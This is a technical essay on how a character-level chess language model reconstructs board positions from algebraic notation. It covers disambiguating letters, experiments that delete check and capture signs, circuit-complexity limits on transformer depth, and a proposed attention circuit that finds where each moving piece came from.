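| King | its present square | never | 10.8% |
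| Queen | her present square | with two queens, also lines, blockers and sometimes pins | 12.3% |
| Bishop | the present square of the bishop on the destination's colour | if promotion puts a second bishop on that colour | 15.2% |
| Knight, after an even number of knight moves by that side | both knights' present squares and the destination's colour | with one knight, its square is enough; promotion can break the rule | 17.4%, including the next row |
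| Knight, after an odd number | both present squares, how knights move, and sometimes pins | with one knight, its square is enough | included above |
| Rook | both present squares, often the squares in between, and sometimes pins | with one rook, its square is enough | 14.0% |

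## What do the extra letters tell a reader, and what does their absence tell?

The origin square is hardest to find for rooks and knights, whose moves also most often have a disambiguator, like the "b" in "Nbd2". A disambiguator narrows down the origin and shows that another piece of the same type could legally have moved to the same square. If there is no disambiguator, no other piece of that type could have.

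### The rule

FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation* covers two identical pieces that can move to the same square. If they stand on the same rank, the player writes the file of the one that moves, so with knights on e1 and g1, a move to f3 is "Nef3" or "Ngf3". If they stand on the same file, the player writes the rank, so knights on g1 and g5 give "N1f3" or "N5f3". If they share neither rank nor file, FIDE prefers the file, so knights on d4 and h2 give "Ndf3" or "Nhf3".

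*PGN-Standard.txt* makes this a strict order: the file letter if that is enough, otherwise the rank digit, otherwise both. Both are necessary only when the moving piece shares its file with one rival and its rank with another, which takes at least three pieces of the same type. Suppose White has promoted two pawns and has queens on e4, h4 and h1, all of which can reach e1:

| Queen that moves | Written move | Reason |
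|---|---|---|
| e4 | Qee1 | no other queen is on the e-file |
| h1 | Q1e1 | the h4 queen is also on the h-file, but no other queen is on the first rank |
| h4 | Qh4e1 | the h1 queen shares its file and the e4 queen shares its rank |

A move needs extra letters only if another piece of the same type could legally move to the same square, so the knight move in the earlier pin example is written simply as "Ne2". FIDE's appendix doesn't cover pins.

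### What a disambiguator shows about other pieces

A knight's move from g1 to e2 is always "g1e2" in UCI, but in SAN it can be "Ne2", "Nge2" or "N1e2", depending on where the player's other knight is.

Someone following a game can sometimes use the extra letter or digit in a move to locate another piece. If a knight goes from g1 to e2 and the move is written "N1e2", another knight on the g-file could also have reached e2. That knight must be on g3, the only other g-file square a knight's move from e2.

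Rook moves can reveal even more, because rooks need clear lines. In the earlier example, White had rooks on a1 and f1 and played 9.Rad1. The "a" shows that the a1 rook moved, so b1 and c1 were empty. It also shows that the f1 rook could have gone to d1, so e1 was empty too. A reader who had forgotten to remove White's bishop from c1 could use this to correct the mistake.

*Problems which depend on SAN disambiguation* (2004) collects puzzles in which one written move is enough to reconstruct the whole game. One of them gives only Black's fourth move, "Raxa3". The "a" means that Black's other rook could also have captured on a3, and only one sequence of seven earlier moves makes this possible.

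### What a missing disambiguator shows

If two rooks both seem able to reach d1 and the move is written as just "Rd1", one of them could not legally have gone there. Otherwise the notation would have needed an extra letter or digit.

Muller's shortcut was to stop checking once only one candidate was left. When there is no disambiguator, a reader can also stop as soon as one candidate passes every test, because no other candidate can pass them all. For 6.Rd1 in the earlier game, the reader only has to see that the f1 rook has a clear path and that its move leaves White's king safe. The reader doesn't have to look at b1 or c1, and can conclude that at least one of them is occupied.

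A missing letter does not by itself show which piece moved. In the "Ne2" example, it shows that one of the two knights could not move to e2, but the reader still has to find the pin. A missing letter can also expose a mistake without showing how to fix it. If a reader has wrongly cleared both b1 and c1 before 6.Rd1, the missing letter shows that the reader's board is wrong, but the omitted blocker could be on either side of d1.

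Even so, the missing letter helps a reader who is unsure of the position. Suppose the reader thinks one rook could legally make the move with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, and that these are independent. Suppose also that White is equally likely to choose either rook's move whenever it is legal. If players never used disambiguators, the probability that the first rook moved would be $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Under the actual rule, exactly one of the rooks could have moved, so the probability is

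$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.5$, the missing letter raises the probability that the first rook moved from 64% to 90%. The first rook's odds of being able to move are 9 to 1 and the second's are even, so dividing the first by the second gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. A transformer could easily do this, but Chess-GPT may not.

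### How often players' moves need one

The Lichess counts by paralogical give a disambiguator rate for each type of piece. Weighting these rates by how often each type moves gives an overall rate of about 3.2% of all moves, or about two in an average game of 66 moves (33 by each side). Two-thirds of these disambiguators are in rook moves. At that rate, the 16 million games in Chess-GPT's training text would contain more than 30 million disambiguators. These figures exclude the file letter at the start of every pawn capture.

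They also don't show how often a pin makes a letter unnecessary. Players who overlook the pin may write the letter anyway. Mensch-Maschine would probably add it when recording a game by hand, but notes that computer output leaves it out. The PGN standard requires programs to write the minimal form and lets them accept other forms when reading.

Large archives have not always followed the minimal rule. paralogical excluded about 8.2 million Lichess games from before July 2014 because they included rook and knight moves with unnecessary disambiguators. That is a small number compared with the 5.2 billion games in the count, but in those files "Nge2" doesn't prove that another knight could legally have gone to e2. A missing letter is still good evidence that no other knight could have, because unnecessary letters don't make it more likely that a necessary one is missing.

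### Reading a move one character at a time

A parser can look at the whole move at once, but Chess-GPT has to read it one character at a time. The more recent chess models in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which also use a set of 32 characters, read moves the same way. Disambiguators are harder to read one character at a time because they come before the destination square and use the same letters and digits.

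After "Nb", a reader needs the third character to tell whether "b" is the file of the destination, as in "Nb3", or the file of the origin, as in "Nbd2". The two readings always refer to different knights, because a knight never stays on the same file when it moves. If White has knights on b1 and c4, "Nb6" is a move by the c4 knight and "Nbd2" is a move by the b1 knight.

A destination starts with a file letter, so a digit right after the piece letter must be the rank the piece is leaving. If White has rooks on e1 and e5, a reader can tell from "R1" alone that the e1 rook is moving, before seeing any of the destination.

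"Qh4" looks like a complete move but may be the start of "Qh4e1". A reader without a board needs the next character to tell. A space, "+" or "#" means that the queen moved to h4, while a letter means that it moved from there. In "Qh4e1", a reader who knows the position can tell at the "4" that h4 is the starting square, because a white queen already stands there and White can't move another piece onto it.

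A reader who knows the position can also often identify the origin of an ordinary move before reading the whole move. In 2.Nf3, no knight is on the f-file and only the g1 knight can move there, so the "f" identifies the origin, although the destination isn't complete until the "3". In the position before 9.Nbd2 in the FIDE sample game, neither white knight can move to the b-file, so the "b" must be the file of the origin.

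A reader sometimes needs the whole destination square to tell which bishop moved. In the position from Toshniwal and colleagues where "B" could mean either bishop, an "e" as the next character leaves both possible. A "2" then means that the f1 bishop moved, and a "3" means that the c1 bishop did.

| Move | Pieces it might be | Character that settles the origin if the reader knows the position | Character that shows what the letters mean without a board |
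|---|---|---|---|
| 2.Nf3 | knights on b1 and g1 | f | the one after "3" |
| 9.Nbd2 | knights on b1 and f3 | b | d |
| Nbd2 | knights on b1 and c4 | d | d |
| Nb6 | knights on b1 and c4 | 6 | the one after "6" |
| 4.Be3 | bishops on c1 and f1 | 3 | the one after "3" |
| R1e3 | rooks on e1 and e5 | 1 | 1 |
| Qh4e1 | queens on e4, h4 and h1 | 4 | e |

The first character of a pawn move gives the file the pawn started on. In castling, the first "O" identifies the king's starting square. If both castling moves are legal, a reader needs the character after "O-O" to tell which rook moves, because "O-O-O" begins the same way.

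Chess-GPT cannot change what it computed at an earlier character. When it reads the "b" of "Nbd2", it may have to allow for both the knight's origin file and its destination file, and it can record which one the letter means only at the "d" or later. The disambiguator is easy to recognise at that point, since the first of two file letters in a row must refer to the origin. An attention head that looks back one character could detect this.

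Some evidence suggests that Chess-GPT keeps track of its place within a move. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg studied the 8-layer model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal vector down into a few active features from a large set. They ran 100 games through the model and sorted the characters into seven categories, such as full stops, file letters and the "x" of a capture. Almost half of the features were strongly active mainly in a single category. But disambiguators had no category of their own, so the result doesn't show whether the model treats the disambiguating "b" in "Nbd2" differently from the "b" in "Nb3".

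### Deleting the "+" and the "x"

Kutasov and Steinberg also tested how Chess-GPT uses the "+" that marks a check. The "+" is redundant because the position after a move shows whether the king is under attack. When they cut games off just before a "+", the model predicted it about 97% of the time, so it can usually detect that a move gives check.

Kutasov and Steinberg then deleted the "+" after a checking move and had Chess-GPT choose White's reply. The share of legal moves fell from about 100% to 60%, and thirty features that had identified check in earlier work almost never became active. They point out that choosing at random among moves that ignored the check would have done even worse, so the model must have kept some information about the check.

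A later project at a training bootcamp in Oxford repeated the test. Yusuf reports in *Checking out models* that 99.3% of the model's moves were legal with the "+" and 57.6% without it. The team then trained the model further on 10,000 games with every "+" removed. Afterwards, 97.9% of its moves were legal with the sign and 92.2% without it. It also chose the same move with and without the sign 63.0% of the time, up from 43.2%.

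Yusuf concludes that the original model can't detect a check without the "+". That is hard to reconcile with the 97% result, which shows that the model usually detects the check one character earlier. A better explanation is that the missing sign misleads it. In the training games, a move without "+" or "#" never gives check, so deleting the sign falsely indicates that the king is not in check, and the model often follows this indication over its own calculation.

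Models can learn to respond to check without a "+" to mark it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models that read one move per token. Their vocabulary had 1,970 tokens, close to the number of possible moves in UCI, a notation that doesn't mark checks. When the player to move was in check, a fully trained model with 64 million parameters gave only 2% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check. This suggests that Chess-GPT relies on the "+" because it is always there, and could have learned to respond to check without it.

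The model in Yusuf's project may have recovered quickly because it learned a new way to detect check, as Yusuf suggests, or because it simply stopped treating a missing "+" as proof that there was no check. The speed of the recovery doesn't show which. Marosi and Antal also trained a model without ever rewarding it for correct replies to check, and it gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check. Once they started rewarding correct replies, a third of the model's probability moved away from moves that ignored the check within a million tokens, less than 1% of what a new model needed to learn the skill.

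Yusuf's team also deleted the "x" from captures, which lowered the share of legal moves from 99.1% to 89.6%. The smaller drop makes sense because a check restricts the next move, while a reader who knows the board doesn't need an "x" to see that a piece has landed on an occupied square. People also manage without it. FIDE makes both "x" and "+" optional and prints a version of its sample game without either.

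Further training without the "x" did not help. After 10,000 such games, the model made legal moves less than half the time, even with the "x" restored. Yusuf suggests that the "x" may matter more to how the model reads a move, or that the training setup may have been flawed. Because the setup may have been flawed, it is hard to draw any conclusion from this part of the experiment.

Neither project deleted a disambiguator. The "+" results make it plausible that Chess-GPT also relies on disambiguators being accurate, and treats a missing one as a sign that only one piece could have moved. But a model that tracks the board can infer the "+", whereas the "b" in "Nbd2" records which of two legal moves was played, which can't be determined from the position before the move. Deleting the "b" leaves "Nd2", which doesn't specify which knight moved and wrongly implies that only one could have.

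The size of the drop after deleting "+" also can't predict the effect of deleting a disambiguator, because a model that misses a check can make an illegal move immediately, while one that misplaces a knight often won't. A deletion test for disambiguators would therefore have to check which square the model treats as empty, as well as whether its next move is legal.

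## Why can a transformer not simply replay the game move by move?

Only about one move in thirty has a disambiguator. For most of the others, a reader needs to know something about the position before the move, and that position depends on which squares earlier moves emptied. Finding where one piece came from can therefore require first finding where others did.

A chess program deals with this by going through the game in order. Call one player's turn a half-move. Let $B_t$ be the board after *t* half-moves and $m_t$ the text of half-move *t*. The program computes

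$$B_t=U(B_{t-1},m_t)$$

where *U* finds the one square in $O(B_{t-1},m_t)$, empties it and puts the piece on its destination. In a game with 40 moves by each side, the program applies *U* 80 times, each time to the result of the step before. The smaller Chess-GPT has 8 layers, so it can do only 8 layers of computation in a row, however long the game is.

### What later tokens can read from earlier ones

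Chess-GPT runs all its layers on every character, so it might seem able to update the board once per move and pass the result along. Its architecture rules this out. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at token *i* after layer $\ell$. Then

$$x_i^{(\ell)}=f_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,x_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

so each layer sees earlier tokens only as the previous layer left them. If the model finishes its board at layer 5 while reading one move, layer 5 can't use that board while reading the next move. Only layers 6 and above can. If every update took one layer, the board after *t* half-moves would not be ready before layer *t*. The 8-layer model would run out of layers after four moves by each side, and the 16-layer model after eight.

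The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, compares a transformer to a program whose memory is divided into blocks, one for each layer. At every token, the program writes to each block once and reads from it once, in a fixed order. Later blocks hold more finished results, but the program reads them when it has less computation left to use them. This seems wasteful when the model is generating text, because the early layers can't read the finished results from earlier tokens even though those results already exist. The restriction exists for training, where it lets the model process all the tokens of a known text at the same time, one layer after another. If the first layer needed finished results from earlier tokens, the model would have to complete each token before starting the next.

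When the model generates a game, information can get from its last layer back to its first only through the characters it writes, which become part of its input. A model that could write notes might record the whole board this way, but Chess-GPT writes only moves. After it writes "Nf3", the input to its first layer shows that a knight is on f3, but not that g1 is empty.

Suppose layer 5 contained a calculator that always returned the square a piece left, given the correct board before the move and the text of the move. Getting that board would require its outputs for the earlier moves, which first become readable at layer 6. The calculator would therefore have to use a board that layers 1 to 4 had assembled without those outputs, and anything it read from earlier moves would be only partly computed.

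The model could instead have a copy of the calculator in each of several layers. The first copy would handle moves whose origins don't depend on any other origin, the second would handle moves whose origins depend only on those, and so on. Because layers don't share parameters, the model would have to learn how the pieces move all over again for each copy. It would need as many copies as there are moves in the longest chain where each origin depends on the one before. If that chain included every move of an 80-half-move game, the model would need 80 copies.

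### Doing many steps in a few layers

Some long sequences of updates don't have to be worked through in order. If a light is off at first, it will be off after 80 presses of its switch, because 80 is even. The parity rule for knights also uses only the number of knight moves. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* found that such shortcuts exist much more generally, for automata, which are machines that are always in one of a finite number of states and change state with each input. It found that shallow transformers can simulate automata with far fewer layers than the automata take steps.

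One general method is to combine updates in pairs. In UCI, the moves g1f3 and, later, f3e5 combine into one update that moves whatever stood on g1 to e5 and leaves g1 and f3 empty. A reader can combine them without knowing what was on g1, though castling, en passant and promotion need extra care. Repeating this reduces 80 updates to 40, then 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1, which takes seven rounds instead of 80 steps. The 184 half-moves that fit in Chess-GPT's input would take eight rounds.

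Combining moves into one instruction is harder because the notation usually omits the square a piece came from. After "Nf3" and then "Ne5", a knight is on e5, but the first move could have started from g1 or d2, and a different knight on c4 could have made the second. The combined instruction would need a separate case for each possibility, and for a rook the cases would depend on any pieces that might block its path.

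### A proof that tracking chess can be hard

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that tracking chess in UCI notation is "NC¹-complete". The term comes from the study of circuits, which are networks of simple gates with signals running in one direction. Two classes of problem matter here:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. The gates can have any number of inputs and can check whether at least *k* of them are on. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but only polynomially.
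- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the length then adds only a fixed number of layers. Gates in these circuits have at most two inputs.

An NC¹-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NC¹. If the fixed-depth circuits of TC⁰ could solve one such problem, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most researchers believed in 2024 that the classes are different. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the classes differ, no such transformer can correctly track UCI games of every length.

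The proof turns a shuffling puzzle, already known to be NC¹-complete, into chess. The puzzle is to tell whether the first of five balls in a row is back in first place after a long list of swaps. In the chess version, a black rook on a8 stands for the first ball, and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8 stand for the others. Swapping the first and third pieces takes twelve half-moves. The piece on a8 goes to c8 by way of a7 and c7, and the piece on c8 goes to a8 by way of c6 and a6, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. The text "a8a7" is the same whether the rook or a queen moves, so working out whether the rook ends on a8 solves the puzzle. The starting position can arise in a normal game, and all the moves are legal if we ignore draws by repetition.

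Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that standard notation (SAN) may make chess easier to track. They don't explain why, but it does in their example. Black has only one rook, so in SAN the last move beginning with "R" shows where it is, and a reader can ignore all the swaps before it. The footnote leaves open whether a different sequence of moves could make SAN equally hard, perhaps one where the difficulty lies in working out the origin squares.

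The proof also doesn't rule out a transformer tracking real games, because it concerns the hardest sequences and inputs that can grow without limit. Chess-GPT's input never exceeds 1,023 characters. For any such limit, some fixed number of layers is enough, and the method of combining updates in pairs suggests that this number need not be large.

Even when a fixed-depth solution exists in theory, a transformer may not learn it. Merrill and colleagues trained several kinds of network to combine long sequences of operations, using three sets of 60 operations each. The first set was rearrangements of five objects, as in the puzzle, and the second was addition on a clock with 60 hours, where order makes no difference. In the third, order matters, but circuits of fixed depth can still solve the problem. Simple recurrent networks, which update a stored state at every step, learned all three sets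 with a single layer. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer for both sets in which order matters, including the one that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

### How long the chains are in a real game

Many chess moves don't affect one another, so treating each origin as dependent on the whole game so far greatly overstates the problem. The earlier game with the pinned knight can be continued to show this:

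1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2 d5 6.Ng3 h5 7.Bd3 h4 8.Ne2

White plays "Ne2" twice, from different squares. For each of the 15 half-moves, we can list the earlier origin squares a reader must work out before finding that move's origin. Squares the text names, such as the destinations of earlier moves, don't count because the reader can look them up directly.

| Half-move | Origin | Earlier origins needed | Length of the chain |
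|---|---|---|---|
| 5.Ne2 | g1 | 1.d4 | 2 |
| 8.Ne2 | g3 | 1.d4, 5.Ne2 | 3 |
| the other 13 | various | none | 1 |

For most of the moves, finding the origin square doesn't require knowing the origin of any earlier move. For example, 6.Ng3 must be a move by the knight that had just landed on e2, wherever it had come from, because no other square where a white knight had started or landed is a knight's move from g3.

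To tell which knight moved in 5.Ne2, the reader has to notice that the c3 knight is pinned. The text shows where the bishop and White's king are, but the bishop pins the knight only if d2 is empty, and d2 is empty because the pawn on d4 came from there.

At 8.Ne2, a reader who lists every square where a white knight has started or landed will find three within reach of e2: c3, g1 and g3. The c3 knight is still pinned. There is no knight on g1, but the reader knows this only after working out that 5.Ne2 was played from there. The longest chain in the game is therefore

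$$\text{1.d4}\;\rightarrow\;\text{5.Ne2}\;\rightarrow\;\text{8.Ne2}$$

The origin of 8.Ne2 doesn't depend on the origins of the other 12 half-moves before it. A program that replays the game takes 15 steps, but three rounds of computation would be enough to find every origin.

The lack of a disambiguating letter in 8.Ne2 shortens the chain further. A white knight is certainly on g3, because 6.Ng3 put it there and no later move has captured it or moved a white knight. It can legally go to e2, and the move would need an extra letter if another knight could too. The reader can therefore tell that the g3 knight moved without knowing what is on g1. This reasoning doesn't work for 5.Ne2, because the knight that is certainly on c3 is pinned and can't move.

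In the first 21 half-moves of the FIDE sample game, through 11.Kb1, each move's origin square can be found without first finding another's, so every chain has length 1. Black's knight goes from g8 to f6, e4 and d6, but at each step only one of the squares where a black knight has started or landed is a knight's move from the destination.

Longer chains are possible, especially with rooks. Whether a rook's path was clear can depend on whether a knight had left a square along it, which can in turn depend on a pin. Captures can also extend a chain when the reader has to know which of two identical pieces was taken. Two opening sequences don't show how long chains usually get, particularly in endgames where both sides still have two rooks. But every SAN move shows what kind of piece is now on the destination square, so the reader can often work from that instead of tracing earlier moves.

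UCI has chains too, but they come from working out a piece's type. A reader of UCI can usually tell whether a square is occupied by finding the last move that mentions it. The square is occupied if it was that move's destination and empty if it was the origin. To learn what type of piece is on the square, the reader may have to trace the piece back to the start of the game. The shuffling puzzle is hard in UCI because it makes these chains as long as the game.

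### Tracking pieces with the origins in the text

Chess-World-Model, the benchmark by Walker and Lyons, shows how well models of different depths can track a game when the notation includes every move's origin square. The models read one UCI move per token. After each move, they must give 75 facts about the position: the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 are right. Unlike Chess-GPT, these models receive the correct position after every move during training.

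Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent models: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent model carries a stored state from move to move, so it can in principle replay the game as a chess program does. Each type came in four sizes, with 1, 2, 4 or 6 layers and about 3 million to 43 million parameters. All trained only on Lichess games between people.

The researchers tested the models on 10,000 new human games and on 10,000 games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths. The table gives the percentage of positions that were exactly right.

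| Layers | Transformer, human games | Recurrent models, human games | Transformer, random games | Recurrent models, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.69 | 41.23–51.97 | 12.38 | 19.44–26.47 |
| 2 | 74.44 | 96.57–99.12 | 39.10 | 74.65–88.43 |
| 4 | 99.86 | 99.85–99.94 | 92.51 | 94.40–98.06 |
| 6 | 99.96 | 99.95–99.99 | 97.38 | 96.60–99.03 |

The human games average 69 half-moves. A transformer with four layers can't replay that many one at a time, yet it gets 99.86% of positions exactly right. Repeatedly combining the 69 updates in pairs would take seven rounds, which is still more than four layers, so the model must use a method with fewer sequential steps, at least for most positions.

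Memorised games don't account for the scores. About 17% of the positions in the human test are reached by a sequence of moves that also occurs in the training games. The 6-layer transformer still gets 99.95% of the remaining positions right.

With one or two layers, the transformer does much worse than the recurrent models, which fits the idea that depth matters. But the larger models are also wider, so the improvement from one layer to six isn't due to depth alone. Small models also struggle for reasons other than a lack of sequential steps, since the best one-layer recurrent model has a step for every move and still gets barely half the positions right.

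Random games are harder for every model. Every move in them also occurs somewhere in the training games, but the positions are unfamiliar, so a method that relies on what people usually play will fail more often. The 6-layer transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without an error, but only 76.6% of random games of the same length.

The random games averaged 328 half-moves before Walker and Lyons cut them, and on the uncut games the 6-layer transformer's share of exact positions fell to 72.93%. In some of the positions it got wrong, every piece was on the correct square. The transformer had all 64 squares right in 81.25% of positions and both move counters right in 84.85%. Including the counters in the score also changes how the models rank. Gated DeltaNet had the lowest score for exact positions, at 61.19%, but it got the board right in 87.44% of positions, more often than the transformer.

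For ordinary games, then, tracking the pieces doesn't take more layers than Chess-GPT has, provided that the text includes the origin squares. If a model of similar size has more trouble with SAN, the hidden origins may be one cause. But Chess-GPT also has to assemble moves from single characters and learn about the board from next-character prediction alone, so comparing its scores with those of Walker and Lyons doesn't show how much difficulty the hidden origins add.

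A fairer comparison would train the same models on the same 10 million games, with each move rewritten as a single SAN token and nothing else changed. The random games would be a more useful test than the human games, because the larger models already make almost no errors on human games when the text gives each move's starting square. Random play also leads to piece arrangements that people seldom reach, so a model would have fewer familiar patterns for guessing which rook or knight had moved.

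## Could attention look up where the piece last landed?

Because SAN records the square where a piece lands, a reader can often tell where a knight came from by looking back to where it last landed. One forum commenter thought language models could easily do the same for most pieces. The commenter suspected that ChatGPT and GPT-4 lost track of games after the opening because by then several earlier moves could seem to give a piece's current position, and many pieces had been captured.

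Training could produce a last-arrival lookup circuit based on this idea. When the model reads a move, an attention head would find the earlier move that brought the piece to the square it is now leaving.

### The circuit step by step

For "Nf3" in Chess-GPT, the circuit would work like this:

1. At the "3", heads in an early layer copy over the "N" and the "f", along with whose move it is.
2. The MLP combines these facts into "a white knight has arrived on f3".
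3. A head in a later layer compares f3 with the arrivals stored at earlier moves. It gives most of its weight to a white knight's arrival on a square that is a knight's move from f3, and favours recent arrivals over old ones.
4. The head copies that square to the "3" as the origin, and later layers can mark it as empty.

The model applies the same parameters to every token, so steps 1 and 2 also store an arrival at the last character of each earlier move.

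Step 2 is necessary because a head can't identify a knight's move from separate facts about files and ranks. Suppose each earlier token held its file and rank as two vectors added together. For a given destination, a square's score would then be a number for its file plus a number for its rank. A knight can reach f3 from g5 or h4, but not from g4 or h5. Both pairs contain the files g and h and the ranks 4 and 5, so the scores of g5 and h4 would have the same total as those of g4 and h5. The head therefore could not score both g5 and h4 above both g4 and h5. So the MLP first has to combine the file and rank into a single vector for the square.

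A piece that hasn't moved has no earlier arrival in the text. The head could signal this by attending to the semicolon that opens every game. An MLP neuron could then supply the starting square, because White's knights can reach only a3, c3 and d2 from b1, and only e2, f3 and h3 from g1. If a White knight moves to f3 and has no earlier arrival, it came from g1. This works for kings, queens and bishops too, but two unmoved rooks can both be in line with the same square.

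### The attention score

Let *i* be the token where the model reads the new move, with piece type *T* and destination *d*, and let *j* be the end of an earlier move that arrived on square *a*. The head's score for the earlier move could be

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_{T,d}\cdot k_a}{\sqrt{64}}+m_{ij}+r_{ij}$$

where $q_{T,d}$ is a vector for the destination and $k_a$ is a vector for the earlier arrival. The term $m_{ij}$ is strongly negative if the earlier move was by the other side or a different type of piece, and $r_{ij}$ gets smaller as the earlier move gets older. The head turns the scores into weights with

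$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

so a lead of a few points is enough to take nearly all the weight.

Each head in Chess-GPT has 64 dimensions (512 divided by 8), which is enough to represent any table of scores between 64 squares. To represent such a table, let $k_a$ have a 1 in the position for square *a* and 0 everywhere else, and let $q_{T,d}$ list the desired score for every square. Their dot product is then the desired score for square *a*.

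That construction uses all 64 dimensions and leaves none for the side, the piece type or the age of the move. A knight's moves need far fewer. Number the squares from 1 to 64, and let $t_1,\dots,t_n$ be the numbers of the squares that are a knight's move from *d*. There are at most eight of them. The expression

$$-(t-t_1)^2(t-t_2)^2\cdots(t-t_n)^2$$

is 0 on those squares and −1 or lower on all others. It is a polynomial in *t* of degree 16 at most, so a head can compute it as the product of 17 coefficients and the 17 powers of *t* from 0 to 16. For a rook, which has 14 squares in line with any destination, 29 dimensions are enough. These numbers would be unwieldy, and a trained head would probably use others, but they show that one head has room for the geometry and the other terms.

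### A worked example

In this game, White has made three knight moves before the sixth:

1.e4 c5 2.Nc3 Nc6 3.Nf3 Nf6 4.d4 cxd4 5.Nxd4 e5 6.Nb3

White's knights stood on c3 and d4 before the last move. The arrival on f3 is out of date because that knight has since moved to d4. Suppose an arrival gets 8 points if its square is a knight's move from the destination and loses 1 point for each White move since, while the semicolon always scores 2. The d4 arrival then scores 8 − 1 = 7 points and correctly gets 99% of the weight.

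The stale arrival can't do any harm here. A knight changes square colour with every move, so the square it left one move ago has the same colour as the one it goes to next, and no knight could move directly between them. A square it left two moves ago has the opposite colour, so it can cause trouble. After 6...Be7, White could play 7.Nd2 with the b3 knight or 7.Nb5 with the c3 knight. The table gives the head's weights for all three moves, rounded to the nearest percent.

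| Earlier arrival | 6.Nb3 (from d4) | 7.Nd2 (from b3) | 7.Nb5 (from c3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3, on move 2 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| f3, on move 3 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| d4, on move 5 | 99% | 0% | 94% |
| b3, on move 6 | not yet played | 95% | 0% |
| none (the semicolon) | 1% | 1% | 2% |

For 7.Nd2, the stale f3 is also a knight's move away, but the preference for recent arrivals strongly favors b3. For 7.Nb5, the same preference selects the wrong square. The knight that moves has been on c3 since move 2, and the stale arrival on d4 is more recent. The head would identify d4, which was already empty, as the square the knight left, and the model's board would keep a third white knight on c3.

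Any fixed preference for recent or old arrivals gets some of these cases wrong. The model needs information that the knight is no longer on d4, and this has to come from another token because a later move can't change what the model stored at "Nxd4".

### Captures, blockers and pins

The arrivals of captured pieces also stay in the move list. In the earlier game where White's bishop took a knight on c6, Black's next knight move was 5...Ne7, with the knight from g8. The head would find the arrival 2...Nc6, and c6 is a knight's move from e7. Since the g8 knight had never moved, only the semicolon would represent it, and the head would attend more to the captured knight's arrival.

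Rooks are harder to look up because other pieces can block them. Suppose White has castled kingside, the queen is still on d1, and b1 and c1 are empty. "Rc1" must be a move by the a1 rook, because the queen blocks the one on f1. But the lookup also finds the rook that arrived on f1 when White castled, and f1 is on the same rank as c1. The score depends only on the two squares, so the queen between them doesn't change it. The model could include the occupied squares in the destination vector, but it would then need information about much of the board before it looked up the origin.

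The lookup would get two earlier rook examples right without using any information about blockers. In both 6.Rd1 and 10...Re8, the rook that moved was the one that had castled, and the other had never left its corner. A test of only such moves would overstate how well the circuit works.

Pins cause a similar error. In the game with the pinned knight on c3, the lookup would choose c3 as the origin of 5.Ne2, because a knight had arrived there and the g1 knight had not yet moved. A network can learn to detect pins if it is given the board position. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a linear probe on a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that receives the position as input detected absolute pins much better than several baselines, including an untrained model. But a pin involves at least three pieces, so an attention score between two squares can't detect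 one unless another part of the model has already combined the information about those pieces.

This doesn't matter for kings, lone queens and bishops, which made 38% of the moves in the Lichess count, because there is only one candidate. Pawn moves and castling need no lookup, so the real test is the 31% of moves made by knights and rooks.

### Finding the origin now or later

A model could find the origin as soon as it reads a move, or leave the question until it needs the board.

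If it finds the origin immediately, it can store the departure next to the arrival. Later tokens can then cancel stale arrivals by adding up all the arrivals and subtracting all the departures. Write $e_s$ for a vector that stands for square *s*, and let knight move *j* go from $o_j$ to $a_j$. As long as no white knight has been captured and no pawn has become one, White's knights are on

$$e_{b1}+e_{g1}+\sum_j\left(e_{a_j}-e_{o_j}\right)$$

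After 6.Nb3 in the worked example, everything cancels except $e_{c3}+e_{b3}$, which is correct. Subtracting captured knights would handle captures. The order of the moves doesn't affect the sum, so a head could collect the terms from every move at once.

This method needs correct departure squares, which come from the lookup. A layer can't use its own results from earlier tokens, so only a head in a later layer could benefit from the cancellation. An error would also persist. If the model recorded d4 as the origin of 7.Nb5, the sum would have an extra knight on c3 and a negative one on d4 from then on.

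A model that waits could ignore pieces that don't matter yet and use later moves as evidence. If White plays "Nd5" some moves after 5.Ne2, and only a knight on c3 could have reached d5, then the c3 knight didn't move to e2 on move 5.

Waiting to find a move's origin makes the comparison harder. To see that the d4 knight left for b3, the model has to compare two earlier moves with each other, but an attention head compares only the current token with earlier ones. The model would first have to copy both arrivals to the current token, along with which came later, and then compare them using MLP neurons. It would have to do this for every piece whose position it needed, with only eight heads per layer to bring in the information. Finding the origin immediately avoids this, because one of the two moves is then the current token.

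Published probe results don't yet show which of these versions a model uses. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that some characters in a PGN string carry little board information, and that there is no clear correct board partway through a move. Researchers have therefore read the board at the full stop after each move number. By then Black has replied, and a model using either version could have finished updating the board. To tell the versions apart, researchers would have to test whether a probe reads g1 as empty at the "3" or at the space after it.

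The same work found very little board information after the first layer of a chess model. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer's output scored 0.01 at reconstructing the board, where 1 is perfect. The lookup would produce this result, since it uses the first layer to gather characters, but so would most other circuits that build the board in stages.

### Heads that follow the pieces

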